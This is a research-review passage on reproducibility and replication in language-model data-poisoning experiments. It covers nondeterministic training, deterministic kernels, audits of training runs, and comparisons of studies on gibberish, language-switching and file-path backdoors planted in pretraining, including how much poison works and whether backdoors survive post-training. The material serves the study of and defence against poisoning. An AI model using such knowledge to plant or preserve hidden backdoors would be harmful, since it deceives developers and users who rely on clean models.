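*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), an early study of image classifiers, reported that training on a GPU produced different models even when the starting weights and batches were fixed. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) summarises those results and attributes around 74% of the variation in test accuracy and more than 87% of the variation in loss to the GPU alone.

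Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, separated the two kinds of chance more fully. They trained one group of models with new seeds and deterministic arithmetic, another with fixed seeds and ordinary arithmetic, and a third with both kinds of chance. These are the standard deviations of test accuracy, in percentage points, on one type of GPU:

| Network and dataset | Both kinds of chance | New seeds only | Hardware and software only |
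|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each figure comes from ten models or fewer, so small gaps between columns mean little. But fixing the seeds clearly left a lot of variation, and accuracy on individual classes varied much more than overall accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that removing only some sources of randomness does not effectively reduce the uncertainty.

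The best evidence on language models comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they took a released 1B model, trained on 100 billion tokens, and retrained it from scratch twice with its original seed. They checked that the starting weights and data order matched exactly. The GPUs and some library versions differed from the original run's but were the same for both new runs.

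In a short test of three runs with the same settings, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed after one step, by a few millionths of their overall size. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. Using two machines with the same type of GPU instead of one hardly changed this. The logged loss, printed to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26, so until then the runs would have looked identical to anyone who checked only the log.

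Chang and colleagues then gave the finished models the same safety training and tested them on 3,212 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt, calculated the share that were not refusals, and correlated these shares between models, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Distance between pretrained weights, relative to different seeds | Correlation across prompts |
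|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0% | 0.985 |
| A pretraining seed, but separate runs | about 94% | 0.844 |
| Only the training data | 100% | 0.814 |

Models trained with the same seed were only slightly more alike than models trained with different seeds. On harmless prompts they were no more alike, and the first repeat had a correlation of 0.793 with the original, compared with 0.851 for models with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order did not make models detectably more alike.

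The study repeated only one seed at this size, and its error ranges account for variation across prompts but not across pretraining runs. The small advantage of 0.844 over 0.814 might therefore not hold for other seeds. The gap between either figure and 0.985 is much less likely to be due to the choice of seed.

Average quality was far more reproducible than individual answers. After step 10,000, the repeats' loss on held-out text stayed within about 0.011 of the average for the three released runs, and the released runs themselves differed from that average by up to 0.0083. By this measure, the repeats reproduced the distribution of outcomes, although they did not reproduce the exact model.

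These results suggest that sharing a seed does little to keep a clean and a poisoned model alike after a full pretraining run, even without the added disturbance from the poison. The correlations are across prompts, so they do not give ρ, the correlation across seeds that determines how many pairs a researcher needs. Reusing the seed is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort and prevents accidental differences in the data.

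Fine-tuning is more reproducible. Two of Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs with the same seed began to differ at the third step, but even models with different post-training seeds ended with a correlation of 0.985 if they came from the same pretrained model. A researcher who poisons only the fine-tuning data can therefore expect hardware to matter much less, unless the outcome is close to a threshold. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) describes experiments on an unusual type of small language model. Repeats with the same seed usually differed by no more than about 0.02 nats, but in one setting rounding differences could decide whether training stalled.

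### Making inference repeatable

A deterministic kernel always gives the same output for the same input on the same machine. A batch-invariant kernel also gives each example the same result whatever else is in the batch. Both properties matter when researchers test a model, because a server groups requests into batches whose sizes depend on how busy it is.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large language model 1,000 times and always chose the most probable token, which should have produced identical answers. They got 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, whose results for a prompt don't depend on how many others are processed with it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a poisoning experiment, this variation could turn a success into a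 failure on a triggered prompt without any change to the model.

In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 42 seconds with improved batch-invariant ones. Later software reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for the two faster attention systems in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to choose among several batch-invariant kernels without letting the current batch affect the choice, aiming to nearly match ordinary speed.

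For most measurements of attack success rate, a researcher can accept this noise and sample more answers. The noise matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers, so one changed token changes the later training data. LMSYS and a partner project produced two reinforcement-learning runs of an 8B model with identical curves. This required deterministic settings in several libraries, a fixed method of communication between GPUs and an older attention kernel. At the time, their inference software gave identical results on repeated runs when a model ran on one or two GPUs, but not reliably on more. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this by adding the partial results in the same tree-shaped order, regardless of how many GPUs hold them.

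### What exact training costs

To make training deterministic, programmers replace the shared totals in the backward pass. DeepSeek's engineers give each group of cores its own storage for partial totals, then add those totals in a fixed order. They describe the overhead as minimal, but *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of a popular attention kernel can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling methods rearrange the work so that cores spend less time waiting for their turn to add, which speeds up the deterministic backward pass by up to 1.28 times.

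These figures are for attention only, so the whole run slows down by less. If the affected part takes 20% of the training time and loses 37.9% of its speed, the run takes about 12% longer. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, which is plausible with a slowdown of this size.

Getting the same bits on different types of chip slows training much more than getting them on a single type. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, made all chips treat numbers near zero the same way, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and a position. They also defined the training data as a single sequence of windows that does not depend on the number of GPUs. The table compares training speeds, in tokens per second, on machines with eight H100 GPUs each.

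| Machines | Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | Exact, 16-bit | Exact, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On one machine, exact 16-bit training was about 12 times slower than the ordinary version. The 8-bit version was about seven times slower on one machine and five times slower on six, partly because a slow network slowed the ordinary version by a larger proportion. In the actual run, the team also calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, after every step, which took about six seconds and reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second.

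At that speed, the 27.8 days of training covered about 400 billion tokens. Ordinary PyTorch would have needed about four days on the same six machines. In the time one exact run took, the team could have trained the model six times with different seeds. They expect to remove most of the time spent on hashing, so exact training could get faster, but getting exact results across chips currently makes training much slower.

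### Letting someone else check a run

Exact repetition matters most when an outside auditor needs to check whether a developer trained on the declared data. If repeating the same training run can give different weights, the auditor has to accept some difference, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide the use of undeclared data within that margin.

Srivastava and colleagues addressed this by recording how the trainer rounded numbers. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and rounds each intermediate result. Rounding removes most of the tiny differences between GPUs, but a difference remains when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.4999 becomes 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records "down", and the auditor follows the record and also gets 2.

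Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who gets 3.0001 and also rounds up will get 4. The trainer therefore records a decision only when the result is far enough from a number that the rounded format can represent. The auditor rounds all other results to the nearest value. Recording fewer decisions also makes the record smaller.

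Both parties also store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, in which each higher entry is a hash of the entries below it. If the top entries match, so do all the checkpoints. If not, the parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Both models are far smaller than those trained in modern pretraining runs.

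Open-1B's arithmetic gives the same result on every supported chip, so its auditors need no rounding record. Donaghy and colleagues released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so many people can divide the audit, each replaying a few steps on a single machine and comparing the results with the published hashes.

Replaying only some training steps may be enough to expose undeclared poison. If 250 poisoned windows fell in 250 different steps and auditors replayed a random 1% of all steps, they would catch at least one poisoned step about 92% of the time. If an attacker packed the poison into five steps, the same audit would miss it about 95% of the time, so replaying every step still matters.

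The audit shows that the declared data and code produced the model, but not that the data are harmless. If the developer unknowingly included a poisoned public web page, the model would still pass. In a poisoning experiment, an auditor could confirm that a clean and a poisoned run differed only in the declared slots, but would still need placebo runs or more seeds to attribute a small effect to the poison's content.

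### The price of repeating a large run

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token. The forward pass needs roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass roughly four. For the largest model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, this gives

6 × 13 billion weights × 260 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Training nine such models, with three seeds at each of three poison counts, took about 1.8 × 10²³ operations in total. By the same calculation, all 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³, so these nine used almost three-quarters of the computing.

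| Model size | Training tokens | Operations per run | Runs for the price of one 13B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12B | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | about 470 |
| 2B | 40B | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | about 42 |
| 7B | 140B | 5.9 × 10²¹ | about 3 |
| 13B | 260B | 2.0 × 10²² | 1 |

When the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the model's size, training compute grows with the square of that size, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much compute.

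Chang and colleagues' repeat of the 1B model took about 745 H200 GPU-hours. At the same number of operations per GPU-hour, a 13B run would take about 25,000 GPU-hours, and nine would take about 26 GPU-years. These estimates are rough because larger runs also spend time on communication between machines. If each run needed five times as much GPU time, as in Open-1B, the nine runs would take about 130 GPU-years.

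Researchers usually train several seeds at small sizes and only one or a few at the largest. To extend the small-scale results to large models, they have to assume that the seed matters about as much at both sizes. Suppose that an attack's success rate has a standard deviation of eight points among small models, and that a single large model scores 60%. Reporting 60%, give or take 16 points (two standard deviations), would use the variation among small models to estimate the large model's error range.

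Some evidence supports this assumption. Chang and colleagues compared models with different pretraining seeds at three sizes and found similar correlations, of 0.784 at 150M parameters, 0.770 at 300M and 0.814 at 1B. But the spread in attack success between runs can change with model size. In the agentic backdoor study, success rates for the three runs with the file-path trigger spanned 59 points at 1.7B but only 9 at 4B, where the attack nearly always succeeded.

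Researchers must also assume that the effect itself changes smoothly with model size, and that nothing else changes with size. But larger models often need a different learning rate, batch size or division of work among chips, so a trend across sizes may reflect these settings as well as model size.

Training even a second seed at the largest size helps check an error range borrowed from smaller models. If the small models have a standard deviation of two points across seeds and the two large ones differ by 20, the borrowed range is almost certainly too narrow. A difference of one point would be weaker evidence that the range is right, because two runs can easily agree by chance.

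### Exact repeats or more seeds

Exact repeats make mistakes much easier to find. Before repeating the 1B run, Chang and colleagues tested their reconstruction of the training setup on a 150M model. They had expected its perplexity to stay within 1% of the released run's on all 11 test sets, but the largest gap was 4.7%. The gap could have come from a mistake in the setup or from ordinary hardware noise. To find out, they had to train another copy for 7,500 steps, and their own two runs differed by at least as much. If the arithmetic had been exactly repeatable, comparing the weights after one step would have exposed many kinds of mistake.

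*DeepSeek-V4* gives a similar reason for deterministic training: engineers can replay a sudden rise in the loss and look for its cause. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues from results on inference that exact repetition of large models is a tractable engineering problem, and that the main question is which parts to make exact and what trade-offs to accept.

Making paired runs deterministic removes run-to-run rounding differences from the comparison, so Δ(s) has a definite value that another team could reproduce. That value still describes only one seed, which may be unusual.

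*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) criticizes using one fixed seed for replicability. More than half of the 85 recent language-processing papers it examined used seeds in this or another risky way. It also warns against comparing systems by varying only the seed, so running more seeds does not replace checking other training settings. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) does not claim that its runs can be repeated exactly. The experimenters recorded their software and data in detail, trained with three seeds per condition, and looked for effects that held across those seeds.

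Whether to enforce determinism depends largely on how much extra compute it needs. If determinism on one type of machine adds 12% to the training time, the compute for nine ordinary runs is enough for eight deterministic ones. The standard error of an average effect rises by only about 6%, which is reasonable in exchange for easier debugging and a reliable check of the pairing. If exactness across different chips means one run instead of six, the researcher can no longer estimate how much the result varies. Six runs are better for studying what a poison usually does, but an audit of one particular model needs the exact run.

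As a compromise, the team can use deterministic arithmetic only until just before the first substitution, when the clean and poisoned models should still have identical weights. After checking that they do, the team can switch both runs to faster kernels and use the saved compute to run more seeds.

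## Replication by other teams

Another team can check a poisoning result by repeating the run exactly, repeating the experiment with new random choices, or testing the same claim in a different setup. A success or failure means something different in each case.

### Three kinds of replication

In a rerun, the second team uses the original code, data and random choices. If the results match, the published materials produce the reported results, so a mistyped number or an undocumented step is unlikely. A rerun cannot reveal a mistake in the code, because both teams run the same code. If the results do not match, the cause may be missing information, different hardware or an error in the original.

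In a repeat, the team keeps the design but changes the seeds, and perhaps draws new poisoned examples of the same type. If the repeat succeeds, the original result did not depend on one lucky run. To recognise a failure, researchers need to know how much runs normally differ. Suppose the original run had an ASR of 60%, the repeat has 45%, and single runs have a standard deviation of eight points. Two such runs would differ by at least 15 points nearly one time in five, so the repeat does not contradict the original.

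The team can also test the claim in a new setup, with other models, data or settings. Success is the best support for a general claim, since different setups are unlikely to share the same flaw. Failure is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, it may hold only under the original conditions, or the second team may have built a weaker attack. Changing one condition at a time helps to distinguish these explanations.

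### Four image attacks under common conditions

By 2020, researchers had published many attacks on image classifiers but had tested them in different ways. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt four of these attacks, then changed one condition at a time. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, have no trigger and make the classifier mislabel one chosen image. The other two are backdoor attacks triggered by a small patch.

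The original tests of the first two attacks used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition, each with a randomly chosen target and one of ten trained networks. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Near-original conditions | Common training settings | ResNet-18 network | Smaller changes to the images | Pretraining on other images |
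|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% | 25% |

All four attacks did much worse with the common training settings, which were a standard optimiser and random cropping and flipping of the training images. This matters because most people already trained classifiers that way. For convex polytope, Schwarzschild and colleagues give 12% in a table and 19% in their text. They released their code, so a rerun could show which figure is right.

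The high success rates in the first column suggest that the original findings were sound under their own conditions. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on the pair of classes used most in the original tests, less often than on random pairs, so the original researchers had not simply picked easy images. The attacks depended on details of the setup that an attacker would not control, and changing those details could raise or lower the success rate. Convex polytope, for example, did better when the network had been pretrained on other images.

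The team then gave every attack the same test. In one version, they trained classifiers from scratch on 50,000 images, of which 500 were poisoned. Each of the four attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, and even those successes may have been ordinary classification errors. A clean ResNet-18 gets about 95% of these test images right. If its errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would give a random image the attacker's chosen label about 0.6% of the time. A newer attack called Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials, so it was possible to succeed in this test.

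### The gibberish backdoor in three studies

The gibberish backdoor has a better replication record. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in pretraining, Souly and colleagues rebuilt it with new poison and larger datasets, and Bordt and Pawelczyk included it among the ten experiments in their shared run.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues | Bordt and Pawelczyk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 604M to 7B | 600M to 13B | 1.5B |
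| Training tokens | 100B at every size | 6B to 260B, mostly growing with the model | 210B |
| Form of the poison | conversations with gibberish answers | ordinary passages that turn into gibberish | modelled on Zhang and colleagues' attack |
| Amount of poison that worked | 0.001% of tokens or more | 250 documents or more | 0.01% of tokens, the only amount tried |
| Stage tested | after SFT and DPO | after pretraining | after pretraining |
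| Gibberish after the trigger | yes | yes | yes |
| Normal text without the trigger | yes | yes | yes |
| Survival through post-training | yes | not tested | not tested |

Both later studies tested the claim in a new setup instead of rerunning the original experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk designed five of their ten experiments as replications and considered all five successful, saying they reproduced the "conceptual results" of earlier work. That description is right, because their model supports the claim that pretraining poison can plant this backdoor but can't be used to check the exact success rates that the first team reported.

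The studies are also not fully independent, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini are authors of the first two papers and of the 2026 study of agentic backdoors. Researchers who work together may share assumptions about how to build and score an attack. Bordt and Pawelczyk provide the only check in the table by a separate team, though they used a later version of the OLMo models that Zhang and colleagues had built on.

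The first two studies agree surprisingly well on how much poison the backdoor needs, if the amount is counted in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' study, it worked with 250 documents (420,000 tokens) but not with 100 (168,000 tokens), so their threshold lies within the first study's range.

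The two studies agree less closely on poison rates than on token counts. The attack failed at about 0.0028% in Souly and colleagues' smallest dataset but worked at 0.001% in the earlier study. Document counts also match poorly, because the earlier study's conversations were much shorter and a million tokens probably meant thousands of them. The agreement in tokens could be a coincidence, since one team tested after post-training and the other before it. A researcher could check this by varying the length of the poisoned documents while keeping their total number of tokens fixed.

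### Does the backdoor survive post-training?

Zhang and colleagues report that the gibberish backdoor survives SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, but they tested this only for the backdoor that switches from English to German. They did not post-train any of their gibberish models, so their result is not a failed replication of the earlier finding. They also say in their main discussion that they have not assessed survival through realistic post-training.

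Their clean training also directly opposed the planted behaviour. German stood in for harmful behaviour, so they taught the models to answer German questions in English. In the restarted Pythia model, 250 steps of this training reduced the ASR almost to zero, whether or not general instruction tuning came first. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had backdoored through fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the ASR to below 30%.

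The post-training in the first study taught models to give helpful and safe answers but did not target the trigger or gibberish. Both results can be correct, because a backdoor may survive ordinary post-training and still disappear when developers train against the behaviour itself. Developers can do that only if they know or guess what the behaviour is.

Hu and colleagues varied the form of the poison but kept the post-training the same. They used what they call declarations, which state the planted rule in ordinary prose, and demonstrations, which are example conversations. These are the mean success rates for their 4B models after all post-training, with three seeds per condition.

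| Trigger | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of ordinary file paths | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

They suggest that demonstrations teach a response that clean conversations can easily overwrite, whereas declarations teach something more like a fact, which the model can apply in a new format. However, with the rare string, demonstrations did not produce an ASR above 1% at any model size or training stage, so there was no measurable backdoor for post-training to remove. The demonstrations may have failed to teach the behaviour, or taught it in a form that did not carry over to the test format.

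The declaration results do cover models that had learned the chat format. For the file-path trigger, the ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. The later stages of clean training therefore did little to weaken either backdoor.

The form of the poison cannot fully explain the different results, because Zhang and colleagues also used conversations and their gibberish backdoor survived. Conversations may have been enough in their case because producing any gibberish is easier than producing one exact command. The studies also differ in several other ways that could affect the results.

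| Difference | Tested separately? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prose or conversations | yes, by Hu and colleagues | prose worked far better for a planted command |
| Planted behaviour | partly, by Zhang and colleagues | three of four behaviours lasted, and the fourth may never have formed |
| Model size | yes, in both of these studies | larger models were more vulnerable to the planted command, but there was no clear trend for gibberish |
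| Clean training that opposes the behaviour | no | |
| Poison throughout pretraining, or only late in training | no | |
| Post-training that updates all weights, or only a small added set | no | |

The last difference arises because Souly and colleagues post-trained Pythia by adjusting a small set of added weights, and OpenAI's service may have done the same with GPT-3.5-turbo.

Two experiments would settle much of the disagreement without any new pretraining. Researchers could apply the earlier study's SFT and DPO to the gibberish models of Souly and colleagues. They could also make two copies of a model with the German backdoor, then give one ordinary post-training and the other the same number of steps of opposing training.

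Later papers can blur such differences. Hu and colleagues cite both earlier studies as showing that planted behaviours survive SFT and DPO, but only one of them showed this. Earlier, in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

### Count or rate?

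Schwarzschild and colleagues had already found that the poison rate alone does not determine how well an attack works. They kept the rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

Their results also show that a fixed number of poisoned examples is not always enough. In one of their common tests, they used a network pretrained on other images and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Two of their experiments together show how often feature collision succeeded with the same number of poisoned examples in datasets of different sizes.

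| Poisoned images | Success among 2,500 images | Success in a larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% among 5,000 |
| 100 | 59% | 23% among 10,000 |
| 250 | 93% | 14% among 25,000 |

Here the extra clean data clearly weakened the attack. The last row is an extreme case because the smaller dataset had only 250 images per class and all the poison came from one class, which left no clean images of that class.

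One plausible explanation is that feature collision has no trigger. The attacker tries to get one ordinary image misclassified, and clean images of similar things help the model classify it correctly. Clean text doesn't contain the rare trigger, so adding more of it need not weaken the backdoor. This would fit the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found.

They also fitted formulas to their ASRs. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, with k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the formula was

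ASR = (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

By this formula, an ASR of 80% needs about 32 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 37 among 100,000, so the amount of clean data has little effect. The actual runs needed 50 to 90, perhaps because the authors rounded the 0.9, and small changes in that number change the result a lot. They warn that quite different formulas could fit the same points. The formula is therefore better evidence that the required number of poisoned examples grows slowly than it is for any particular number.

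### A theory in which the scaling changes

Halder and colleagues measured harm to predictions on clean text rather than backdoor success. They also offer a mathematical theory of how that harm grows with the poison rate.

They begin with the usual expectation, which assumes that the training loss changes smoothly with the poison rate, ε. A little poison then moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. This increase should therefore grow as ε², so doubling the poison rate should quadruple it.

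In their pretraining runs, the harm instead grew roughly as εᵃ, where a was not a whole number. They explain this by assuming that the data contain rare but extreme examples, and that training limits the influence of any one example to some level τ. A low limit discards useful information from extreme clean examples, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). A high limit gives the poison more influence and causes an error of about ετ^γ. Here β and γ are positive constants that describe the data. The two errors balance when τ is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the harm then grows as

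ε^(2β/(β+γ))

This exponent is less than 2 and need not be a whole number.

The team then solved one model exactly, a form of linear regression in which the probability that an example is larger than t is t^(−q). A smaller q therefore means more extreme examples. The exponent depends on how the number of parameters compares with the number of training examples. The last two columns of the table assume q = 3.

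| Amount of data | Exponent | Value | Reduction in harm when the rate falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and examples grow in proportion | q/(q + 2) | 0.6 | about 4 times |
| Examples far outnumber parameters | 2 − 2/q | 1.33 | about 22 times |

Simulations of the regression model agreed with both exponents, which supports the mathematics but does not show that language models work the same way. To connect the two, Halder and colleagues assume that stopping training after a finite time limits the influence of the poison much as τ does. They offer some numerical evidence for this but call it a "modeling hypothesis". The solved model also assumes that the limit is tuned to the poison rate, and that each poisoned label moves further from the truth as the limit rises.

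The theory does not settle whether a backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset, but it does show why the answer could differ between backdoors and general harm. If the model and its dataset both grow tenfold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the poisoning rate falls to a tenth, and in the example the general harm falls to about a quarter. The findings of Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor would remain about as strong. If both hold, the same number of poisoned documents would do less visible damage to a larger model without becoming less effective at installing a backdoor.

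The theory also gives a reason to compare studies cautiously. The ratio of tokens to parameters fell as models got larger in the runs by Zhang and colleagues but stayed mostly fixed in those by Souly and colleagues. If the scaling of general harm depends on this ratio, two teams could measure different exponents even if neither made a mistake.

### Withheld code and data

Souly and colleagues did not release their code or data, because these might help attackers. They published their findings because the attacks were already in the literature and because publicity helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

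Withholding the files probably does little to stop a capable attacker from planting gibberish, since the poison is simple and other papers describe similar attacks. But it prevents other teams from rerunning the experiment, checking the program for data-order problems that can spoil a comparison, or finding out how long the restarted Pythia runs lasted.

Zhang and colleagues said they would release their code, and they made the poison pseudorandom so that anyone running the code would get an exact copy, which a hash of the file could confirm. Hu and colleagues released code for a more dangerous attack. They had generated their documents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model, so running the same prompts again would normally produce different text. Another team could repeat the experiment with the new text, but would need the saved documents to rerun it exactly.

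Fine-tuning through a company's interface limits replication even when the researchers share everything they have. Souly and colleagues could choose the training examples, the batch size and a multiplier for GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, but OpenAI did not disclose its fine-tuning method. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests, and they could not tell whether the cause was the model's size, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method. If the company changes or withdraws the service, nobody else can repeat the experiment, so it is sensible to run the main tests on an open model as well, as they did.

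Researchers can publish seeds, training settings, the order of the clean data, the positions of the poisoned slots and the result of every run without telling an attacker much about how to write effective poison. They can also publish a hash of the poison, which reveals nothing useful to an attacker but lets a trusted team that receives the files privately check that they are the right ones. Researchers can release complete code for a harmless behaviour, such as switching languages, and withhold only the examples that teach a harmful one.

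Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and test them after all later training is complete. This would provide evidence at a scale that outside teams cannot afford.

Releasing poisoned checkpoints requires more care, because someone could pass one off as a clean model. The risk is small if the model only outputs gibberish after a rare trigger. With such checkpoints, other teams could test whether the backdoor survives post-training and would not have to pay for the pretraining again.
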